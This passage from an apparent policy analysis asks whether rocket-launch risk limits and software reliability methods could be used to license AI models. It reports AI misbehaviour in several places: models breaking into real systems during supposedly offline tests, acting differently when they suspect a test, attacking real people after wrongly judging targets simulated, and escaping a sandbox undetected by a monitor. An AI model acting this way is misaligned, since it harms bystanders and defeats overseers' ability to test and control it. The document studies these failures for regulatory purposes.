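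AI incidents can still help estimate the probability of the early steps of a scenario, as rocket failures do in launch analysis. Cases in which users got past safeguards or an AI agent ignored a restriction provide evidence even if nobody was hurt. There are far fewer cases to count for the later steps, such as turning a harmful answer into a working weapon.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe

A regulator could also ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, but their answers differ widely. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk, as the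 Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026).

More skeptical forecasters give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament that included "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median among AI experts was 3%. These answers predate ChatGPT, and the same people might answer differently now.

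Spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's estimate is at least 1% a year and the superforecasters' is about 0.005%, a 200-fold difference. But even the lower figure is about 50 times the one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction that the individual limit for launches would allow. A regulator who adopted that limit would conclude from either estimate that AI as a whole exceeds it. Neither estimate shows how much of the risk comes from a particular system, which a regulator would need to know to license it.

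Nobody can score these figures the way they score weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, anyone can check whether it rained on about 30 of them. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Surviving a decade would also be weak evidence. The chance of surviving is 90% if the risk is 10%, and 99.95% on the superforecasters' estimate, so survival would favor the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. A forecast may also look wrong because it led governments to take precautions.

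Observers can score the same people on questions whose answers will be known sooner. The median expert in the biology study did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but tests in 2025 found that a model already had. Such results give some reason to trust one forecaster over another, but they don't show that a forecaster can judge the risk of catastrophes, which also depend on how societies respond and on events with no precedent. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them have read the same arguments.

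### How uncertainty multiplies

In a hypothetical scenario, someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. For each of four inputs to the probability estimate, experts agree only on a range whose highest value is ten times its lowest.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Probability that an attempt gets dangerous help past the safeguards | 0.03 | 0.3 |
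| Added probability that the attack succeeds because of this help | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Deaths if it succeeds | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Added expected deaths per year** | **0.0003** | **3** |

The results differ by a factor of 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range is 0.03 deaths per year.

If the errors in the four inputs are independent, all four inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Suppose that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the total then runs from about 0.003 to 0.3 deaths per year, a factor of 100. But the errors may not be independent. In the malware pilot, one group of experts was consistently more impressed by AI than the other, and an expert with that attitude could overestimate several inputs at once. The total could then be close to either extreme.

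Under the same assumptions, the average is about 0.08 deaths per year, more than twice the middle value, because the high outcomes are so much larger than the low ones. A limit on expected deaths applies to this average, which depends heavily on the part of the range that experts know least about.

If four inputs to a launch estimate are each off by a factor of two, the result is typically off by a factor of four. In the AI estimate, each input can be about three times too high or too low, so the result is typically off by a factor of 10, and at worst by a factor of 100. Even these ranges may be too narrow for AI, since the human and simulated experts in the ransomware study differed by a factor of 10 on a type of attack that is already common.

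### The case for using rough numbers

A rough estimate can still be enough to decide whether a model meets a limit, if the limit lies outside the estimate's range. In the invented scenario, the model would fail a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year even on the lowest estimate, and would meet a limit of 24 a year, the figure derived from the comparison with aircraft, even on the highest. The regulator would be unable to decide only if the limit fell within the range, as a limit of 0.1 would.

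Comparisons of risk are often more reliable than estimates of total risk. If a new safeguard cuts the chance of getting dangerous help to a tenth, and attackers don't switch to another method, the expected deaths also fall to a tenth, whether the starting figure was 0.0003 or 3. A developer can therefore use the risk model to choose between safeguards without knowing the true level of risk.

A company that sets a benchmark score above which it will not release a model has implicitly decided how dangerous that score is, even if it refuses to estimate a probability. Writing the probabilities down shows where people disagree, as it did with the two groups in the malware pilot. Wisakanto and colleagues defend their broad bands on similar grounds, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than a precise answer to the wrong one. They add that even a probability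 well below 1% can imply substantial expected harm when a catastrophe could kill millions, so a regulator shouldn't wait for precise data before acting.

The strongest objection is that numerical estimates can look more certain than they are, and that a company with a license at stake will choose the inputs. In the invented scenario, a developer could use the lowest value for every input and report 0.0003 expected deaths a year. Experts consider each of those values plausible, but the result is one-hundredth of the middle estimate. A rule that relies on such estimates therefore has to specify in advance which point in the range the developer must use.

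## How much testing it would take to verify an AI limit

A developer whose risk estimate nobody trusts could try to prove safety by testing, but a limit as strict as the one for launches would require an impractically large number of tests. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁶ per use takes about three million independent trials without a failure. A service that handles a billion conversations a year and is allowed 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year would have to show a probability below 10⁻¹³ per conversation, which takes about 30 trillion trials without a failure.

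### The sample size for an AI service

At one cent per trial, 30 trillion trials would cost $300 billion. Collecting them from ordinary use would take 30,000 years. A busier service would collect trials faster, but it would also need a lower failure probability per conversation, and more trials to verify it, so the wait would be the same.

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the limit. The table covers the three yearly limits that a drafter could derive from the launch rules, applied to a service with a billion conversations a year.

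| Permitted deaths per year | Clean trials needed if a failure kills one person | Clean trials needed if a failure kills 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (collective limit) | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 24 (aircraft comparison) | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 1.25 × 10¹¹ |
| 8,000 (individual limit) | 375,000 | 3.75 × 10⁸ |

A large developer could run 125 million trials. It could not run 30 trillion.

These figures assume that the tester notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half of them, the tester needs twice as many trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard reviewing can be. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched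 about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Thirty trillion trials would be about 62,000 times the number of transcripts in that search.

Self-driving cars are an easier case, because a fatal crash is hard to miss and miles are a clear measure of how much a car has been used. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

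Companies got around this by putting cars into service. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, a little under half of RAND's figure. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so those miles were enough to show about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but not enough to show the same for deaths. AI developers can also count milder harms first, but they would then need evidence that those harms have the same causes as deaths.

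### The 1993 arguments about software

Engineers had this problem with aircraft software long before AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed to fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. The first failure would therefore take an average of about 1.14 million years to appear in a test of one copy, or 114 years if 10,000 copies ran at once.

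They then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, measure how quickly the program improves, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But rarer bugs take longer to find, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

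The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. For a program that runs once a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about 10⁻⁸. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

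John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could show independence at the level required. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failures, and the tester may wrongly conclude that they are a thousand times rarer than they are.

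The one exception is a system that receives one input a day and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input. It needs only about 1.3 years of testing. An AI system that a power plant consults once a day might qualify. A public chatbot is at the opposite extreme because it receives so many inputs a day.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether other evidence could make up for the missing tests. They used a Bayesian analysis. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

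R(t) = ((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b describe the initial belief about the failure rate. For an observer who starts with no particular belief, they use a version that simplifies to t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, this observer should expect a 50% chance of another 1,000. To expect even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion clean hours.

An observer who starts out more confident in the system needs fewer hours of testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that initial confidence. Suppose the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have given the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this to 50%.

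The initial confidence therefore needs evidence of its own, and Littlewood and Strigini found none strong enough. If a company's method has produced n systems and all succeeded, an observer with no earlier opinion should give the next one a chance of success of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so ten successes leave about an 8% chance that the next system fails. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the world.

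These arguments concern very low failure probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can often predict more modest reliability accurately, and Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that a number is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Some regulators have therefore avoided relying on very low failure probabilities. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not allow claims that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other protections had to provide any further safety required. A claimed failure probability of 10⁻¹³ for an AI model would be a billion times lower than the lowest figure those guidelines allowed.

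### Why AI is harder to test than a flight computer

The 1993 calculations assume that the test inputs resemble real use. Engineers know roughly what inputs a flight computer can get from its sensors. But people can ask a chatbot anything, and an agent acting on the internet can meet situations that no tester has set up. If the test leaves out a kind of conversation that makes up one in a million real ones, the model might always fail in those, so the bound can't fall below 10⁻⁶, however many other tests the model passes. A bound of 10⁻¹³ would require a test that covers all but one in ten trillion conversations.

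Attackers make this worse because they look for the untested inputs. A flaw that affects one random prompt in a billion hardly matters if people only meet it by chance, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a general method rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That is real progress, but the time measures how much effort an attack takes, and nobody can convert it into a failure probability per conversation.

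Copies of a model also share every flaw. If a tester gives the same problem to 1,000 copies, the result is closer to one trial than to 1,000. A test of a billion conversations that contains only a million different situations may support a bound nearer to 3 × 10⁻⁶ than to 3 × 10⁻⁹. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, after the same kind of setup error. After deployment, a shared flaw can also cause many failures on the same day if an event triggers it.

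Using a different AI model as a monitor reduces risk less than you would expect from multiplying the two failure rates. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses one dangerous act in 1,000, an undetected dangerous act would occur once in ten million tasks, provided the failures are independent. If the two models learned from similar data and the monitor misses half of the first model's dangerous acts, the rate is one in 20,000.

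Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so a clean record from before the fix is weak evidence about the program after it. If a developer updates a model every month, each version of the example service handles about 83 million conversations. Even if none goes wrong, the bound is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per conversation, equivalent to 36 deaths a year. A developer could argue that a small update preserves most of the old evidence, but there is no accepted way to measure how much.

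### Models that suspect a test

A flight computer runs the same way in a laboratory as in the air, but some AI models behave differently when they seem to be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. If only the other 4% counted as evidence about normal use, the tester would need 25 times as many trials. Even that would be optimistic, because the cases that raise no suspicion are probably unusual in other ways too.

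The evidence is mixed on whether models that consider this possibility act on it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. The experiment added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A tester who used only the labeled task would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five.

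OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot. A false description of the test's purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

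Suspecting a test can also make a model more dangerous. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

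A tester therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness with a fixed factor, because even the direction of the error varies. Developers could measure its effect more often. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. The company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within a few months.

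Testers may also miss some failures. In an AISI simulation described in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Mythos 5.2 tried to get out of a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked its actions but not its written reasoning. With the weakest protections, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A tester who relied on that monitor would have recorded those escapes as trials without a failure. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards, so the 45% figure doesn't describe the public product.

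### Ways to need fewer trials

Suppose a developer has run 30 million representative trials without a failure, which supports a bound of 10⁻⁷ per conversation. The launch figure requires a bound of 10⁻¹³, which is a million times lower. The developer could try to close this gap in several ways.

**Testing parts of the system.** A developer can collect cases in which the model gave a dangerous answer and check how many a separate filter blocks. If the filter blocks all of 3,000 such cases, it probably misses fewer than one in 1,000, so the developer can verify a rate of dangerous answers 1,000 times lower than by testing the model alone. This method doesn't assume that the model and the filter fail independently, because it tests the filter on the model's actual failures. But those failures have to resemble the ones that will occur in use, and attackers will look for prompts that defeat both.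 Many dangerous answers also never lead to a death. If only one in 1,000 did, the verified risk of death would be another 1,000 times lower, but the evidence for that fraction is mostly expert judgment. Nobody has shown a reduction of this size for a deployed AI system against determined attackers.

**Releasing the model in stages** lets real users supply trials that no tester would think of. A year of the example service without a failure would support a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁹, about 30 times lower than the developer's tests could support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live data. The drawback is that the public takes part in the experiment. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a developer who relies only on the clean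 record and doubles its total exposure at each stage faces even odds of a failure at each stage. Small stages limit how many people that failure can reach, unless it is a catastrophe that spreads beyond the users. Deaths that take years to happen, as with a biological weapon, would also come too late to stop the next stage.

**Looking inside the model.** Importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered copy of the model, lets a tester estimate failure probabilities about ten times smaller, but only for the prompts the tester chose. Extrapolating from the worst test prompts can estimate even smaller probabilities, but some of the forecasts are badly wrong. Tools that read the model's internal states may help a tester discard trials in which the model was reacting to the test. Nobody appears to have used them to set an upper bound on a frontier model's failure probability.

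**Conservative Bayesian inference.** An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete description of the observer's initial beliefs, which is hard to defend. The conservative version asks for one belief, such as a 90% chance that the system never fails, and assumes the worst about everything else. Call this belief P, and suppose that if the system can fail, it does so with probability q per use. After n clean trials, the chance of a failure on the next use is

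(1 − P) × q × (1 − q)ⁿ ÷ (P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)ⁿ)

The analyst then picks the value of q that maximizes this chance, and that value is close to 1/n. If q were much larger, the tests would almost certainly have revealed a failure, and if it were much smaller, a failure would be unlikely anyway.

| Initial belief that the system never fails | Highest chance of failure on the next use | Clean trials needed for 10⁻¹³ |
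|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 ÷ n | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| 90% | 0.039 ÷ n | 3.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 99% | 0.0037 ÷ n | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ |

An observer who started out considering every failure probability equally likely would need about 10¹³ trials. Starting with a 90% belief reduces that number by a factor of about 25, and a 99% belief reduces it by a factor of about 250. Engineers might justify such a belief for a short program with a proof, but they can't justify it for a chatbot when testers have broken the safeguards of every system they tried. A developer could instead claim to be 90% sure that the failure probability is below 10⁻¹³, but that assumes most of what the tests were supposed to show, so the method currently adds nothing for a whole frontier model.

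The filter, a year of use and importance sampling would together supply about five and a half of the six missing orders of magnitude if their gains could simply be multiplied, but the gains overlap and depend on the same assumptions. A new attack that gets past both the model and the filter would undo the filter's gain and make the year of clean use irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini similarly expected that combining a good development record with a long clean test would give a better result than either alone, but not a dramatically better one.

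A looser limit would be much easier to verify. A limit of 24 deaths a year requires a bound of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per conversation for the example service, about four times stricter than the 10⁻⁷ that 30 million trials support. A developer could plausibly reach that bound for accidents that kill one person at a time, if the tests resemble real use and no attackers are involved. For failures that each kill 1,000 people, the same limit requires a bound 1,000 times lower, and attacks are among the most likely causes of deaths on that scale.

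## Licensing conditions that need no failure probability

A developer that can't verify how often its model fails may still be able to limit the damage when it does. The FAA licenses unreliable rockets on this principle, because their debris usually falls where there are hardly any people. An AI regulator could take the same approach to some kinds of failure, but not all.

### Containing the harm

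Launch operators can sometimes leave out the failure probability. The rules in the eCFR allow "physical containment" if the operator shows that the vehicle has too little energy for any hazard to reach beyond a defined area, and clears that area of the public. For example, a rocket that can fly at most 20 kilometers, launched from the middle of an empty range 50 kilometers wide, would comply even if it exploded on every flight. The Range Commanders Council prefers this method. Under its 2023 standard, military ranges should strive for complete containment, even of malfunctioning flights, and a commander may rely on a risk calculation only if the mission can't be flown that way.

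The nearest AI equivalent of containment is a model that runs on isolated computers and affects the world only through a few people who check its answers. Even that isolation can fail, as it did in Anthropic tests that were supposed to be offline. A public deployment is much harder to contain. Fuel limits how far a rocket can fly, but a computer worm or a pathogen copies itself, so the harm can keep growing after the model has stopped. Nobody can move the public out of the way of a pandemic the way a launch operator can clear a beach for an afternoon. A developer also can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

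How well a cap on users limits harm depends on the type of harm. Bad medical advice mostly hurts the patients who receive it, so capping the number of patients also limits the harm. A cap on users would do little to limit an epidemic that a single user started.

### Capability thresholds

A license based on capability thresholds would list dangerous abilities, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and contagious pathogen, and, for each one, the safeguards a developer must have in place before releasing a model that has it. The developer would submit test results for the model's abilities and for the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold in developers' own safety frameworks.

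Google DeepMind, for example, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend), along with lower alert thresholds. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. Suppose the alert threshold is a score of 60% and the critical level is 80%. The assumption holds as long as scores rise by less than 20 points between tests, so a new training method that adds 25 points could break it.

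Thresholds also miss dangers that nobody listed. The reviewers point out that Google DeepMind's three categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is itself misaligned. Developers also have commercial reasons to increase some of the abilities that thresholds restrict. For example, a model that understands its own situation is a better assistant but is better at recognizing when it is being tested.

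### Limits on use, access and scale

A license could also specify who may use a model, for which tasks, with what permissions and in how many copies. The developer's compliance with these limits is easy to check from access records.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The agent has a fixed set of permissions, and the company's safety argument covers only three months. A new version of the model cannot add code to the product until RobotCorp has checked it again. The company also restricts its safety and cybersecurity teams' use of the agent, but someone could still use it without being noticed.

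The number of people at risk can be much larger than the number of users. Google DeepMind's safety argument for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model covers only "internal deployment", but the outside reviewers note that this may include all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes products such as Android, Chrome and Search. They also cite a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. Capping the number of users would not by itself address this kind of danger, so a license should also limit which systems the model can change.

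### Withdrawing a model

Flight abort limits the harm after something has gone wrong, and a developer can do something similar by taking a model offline. The launch rules require operators to decide before the flight which limits will trigger an abort. Operators must also allow for loss of tracking data and for the delay between crossing a limit and the system's response, and they must analyze what happens if the abort system fails.

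An AI license could likewise require triggers set in advance, a maximum time for shutting the model down, and regular drills. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a template in which the developer claims that it can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Seven days may be too slow. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

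Shutdown is one of the few parts of AI safety for which testing can produce a useful number. About 120 successful drills would show the 97.5% reliability the FAA proposed for its less demanding abort systems. But a drill tests only whether the developer can act on an alarm. In the template, the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can predict what new attacks will look like, which also means nobody can be sure the monitoring will recognize them.

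Withdrawal also can't undo what the model has already done. RobotCorp could shut down its agent and still have harmful code in robots it had already sold. Users keep any instructions they have copied. A sudden shutdown may cause harm if a hospital depends on the model, so the license should require a fallback. Launch operators similarly have to avoid aborts that would increase the risk to the public.

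None of these conditions work for published weights. A regulator would have to treat publication as its last chance to impose any, and require evidence that covers anything other people might later do with the model.

### Staged release

Launch operators have to review their data between flights. An AI service runs continuously, so its license would have to set points for review. It might allow 10,000 users at first, then a million, then everyone, with a review before each increase.

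The review is most useful if the developer has written down its predictions beforehand. Suppose a developer predicts that its filter will miss one dangerous request in 1,000. During the first stage, testers submit 10,000 such requests, and the filter misses 60 instead of the expected 10. Nobody has been hurt, but the prediction was wrong by a factor of six, and the developer has to find out why before it adds users.

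The stages could begin long before release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize AI developers for concentrating on evidence collected after a model is finished. They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. For AI, these decisions include changing the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons. A regulator could review those choices while they are still easy to change. Launch licensing offers a partial precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service, applicants can ask the FAA to approve parts of an application separately, early in development.

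The trial with RobotCorp ended similarly. The safety argument wasn't ready, so the researchers changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence.

Staged release protects least against misuse. Early users are often selected by the developer, while attackers may get access only at the last stage. In that case, an early stage without incidents is good evidence about accidents but not about attacks.

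### Safety cases and confidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can bring together everything a developer knows, including test results, shutdown procedures and limits on access. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans and had a basic understanding of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both abilities.

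Six outside reviewers examined this argument, each working about one day a week for three months. They found that the company had not defined "severe harm", and they couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model. They also disputed the claim that severe harm requires skillful hiding, because the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures caused large losses without anything being hidden. Knight's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as the level for severe harm, but they cite losses of at least $2 billion from the CrowdStrike failure in Britain alone. The main attraction of safety cases for a regulator is that reviewers can find weaknesses like these without estimating a probability.

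A regulator may still want to know how confident it should be in the argument as a whole. The 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this for a small part of the cyberattack template. The part has seven components, all of which must hold. If they are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the seven:

c⁷ = 0.95, so c = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

Being 95% confident in this part requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 95% confidence in each would give only 70% overall. A complete safety case is much larger. One with 70 such components would need about 99.93% confidence in each to reach the same overall confidence, which is hard to justify when some components concern what attackers will do. Barrett and colleagues note that overall confidence could be higher if several independent arguments supported the same claim.

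Confidence in the argument is also different from the risk it describes. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in an argument that its model's risk is 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year, but the model would cause one death a year on average if the argument were wrong. The risk is then about 0.05 expected deaths a year, 500 times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

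*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigor. Barrett and colleagues found such figures hard to produce but concluded that trying to produce them improved the safety case. A license could therefore require a developer to list and answer every known defeater (a reason to doubt some step of the argument) without setting a minimum confidence.

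A safety case can still become a formality, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". Barrett and colleagues add in a 2026 paper that AI can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody at the company understands them. They propose that the person who makes the decision should have to explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

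The case may not hold for the developer's customers either. Google DeepMind's argument depends on the company's own oversight of the model, but a customer gets the model without that oversight. In other industries, suppliers of safety-critical parts state the conditions under which their safety claims hold. A license could require AI developers to do the same.

### Matching the analysis to the danger

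Regulators can reserve the most demanding analysis for the systems that could do the most harm. The FAA (2021) has two main computer programs for estimating the losses from a launch, and uses the simpler one for flights over thinly populated areas. In its guidance on flight safety analysis, the FAA says it may require a high-fidelity study for some or all phases of a flight. The 2010 edition of the Range Commanders Council's standard added guidelines for reporting the uncertainty in a risk estimate, which matters most when the estimate is close to the limit.

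Carmakers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how exposed people are to it, and how well someone could control the situation. The grade doesn't depend on how likely a part is to fail, and a higher grade requires stronger evidence. The outside reviewers who applied this scheme to Google DeepMind's safety case rated severity as high, exposure as potentially high, and control as uncertain, which points toward one of the stricter grades.

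For AI, a regulator could start with the computing power used in training, though the Frontier Model Forum considers this at best a first filter because small models can be dangerous too. Models trained with enough computing power to pass this filter would undergo ability tests, and the most capable would need a full safety case. But a model's initial grade determines how closely anyone examines it, so if a dangerous model gets a low grade, the brief analysis that follows probably won't reveal the mistake. The regulator could reduce this problem by examining a random sample of low-grade models in depth.

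### Compulsory insurance

Launch companies must also carry insurance for harm to third parties. The FAA sets the amount at the "maximum probable loss", which eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines as the greatest loss reasonably expected from the launch. A loss to third parties counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million, and the cutoff for government property and personnel is one in 100,000.

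The FAA finds the amount in four steps:

1. Simulate thousands of accidents, covering every foreseeable failure at every point in the flight, and give each a probability.
2. Count the casualties in each simulated accident.
3. Combine the results into a frequency-severity curve.
4. Find the largest number of casualties whose probability is still at or above the cutoff, and convert it into dollars.

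Here is an invented launch.

| Casualties | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cutoff falls at 30 casualties. At the $3 million per casualty that the FAA had used since 1988, the company would need $90 million of cover, plus an amount for property damage. A study for the FAA suggested roughly doubling the value per casualty. Little data was available for the study, because no launch or reentry had ever injured a third party and insurers keep data from other industries private.

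The company must insure against third-party claims, but the required amount can't exceed $500 million, or the most the market offers at a reasonable price if that is lower. Above the insured amount, the federal government pays up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $3 billion in 2016, if Congress appropriates the money. The company or whoever else is legally liable must pay any claims beyond that. The government's coverage was due to expire in September 2025, but SpaceNews reports that a defense bill extends it through September 2028.

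If an AI law copied this arrangement, the possible losses would far exceed the coverage. At $3 million per casualty, the insurance and the government's share together cover about 1,170 casualties. The expert estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study imply that highly capable AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 1.2 percentage points. That increase is far above the threshold of one in ten million, so the maximum probable loss would have to include such an epidemic. The loss would be at least $300 billion, or 600 times the $500 million cap on required insurance. Every frontier developer would therefore have to buy a policy at the cap, however careful it was.

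Careful developers might still pay lower premiums, but only if insurers could distinguish them from careless ones. To set a premium, an insurer multiplies the probability of each loss by its size and adds a margin. In the invented bioweapon scenario above, the plausible range ran from 0.003 to 0.3 expected deaths a year. At $3 million per death, expected claims would range from $9,000 to $900,000 a year. An insurer that charges too little could go bankrupt, so it would probably charge for the worst case, exclude catastrophes from the policy or refuse to sell one. Insurance therefore can't replace the missing probability.

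An insurance requirement would still ensure that victims of smaller accidents get paid, and it would give the insurer, whose own money is at stake, a reason to examine the developer. The launch rules contain two safeguards worth copying. A policy must specify every exclusion, and a launch company's breach of the policy doesn't let the insurer cancel the protection. Cover for AI would have to last longer, however. For an orbital launch, it can end 30 days after ignition or the release of the payload, while a biological weapon can take years to develop.

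Insurance also does little to protect people directly. Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer from their list of ways to mitigate risk, because moving the cost to someone else doesn't in itself reduce the harm.

### The hidden risk estimates

All of these conditions depend on judgments about risk, even if nobody writes down a number.

| Condition | Unstated judgment | What an inspector can check |
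|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model just below the threshold is safe enough without the extra safeguards | Test results, and whether the safeguards are in place |
| Cap on access | The harm that this many users could do is tolerable | Access records and permissions |
| Shutdown within a day | Little irreversible harm will happen in a day | Times measured in drills |
| Staged release | A failure at this stage would be tolerable | Whether the results match the predictions |
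| Safety case | The remaining doubts are small | Whether the developer has answered each known doubt |

A critic could say that the regulator has only hidden the estimate where nobody can dispute it. If a casualty limit is too uncertain to enforce, a capability threshold derived from the same guesses is no better founded. For example, the safety case in the RobotCorp trial includes a target of 1 in 10,000, and the researchers list its lack of a derivation as an open defect.

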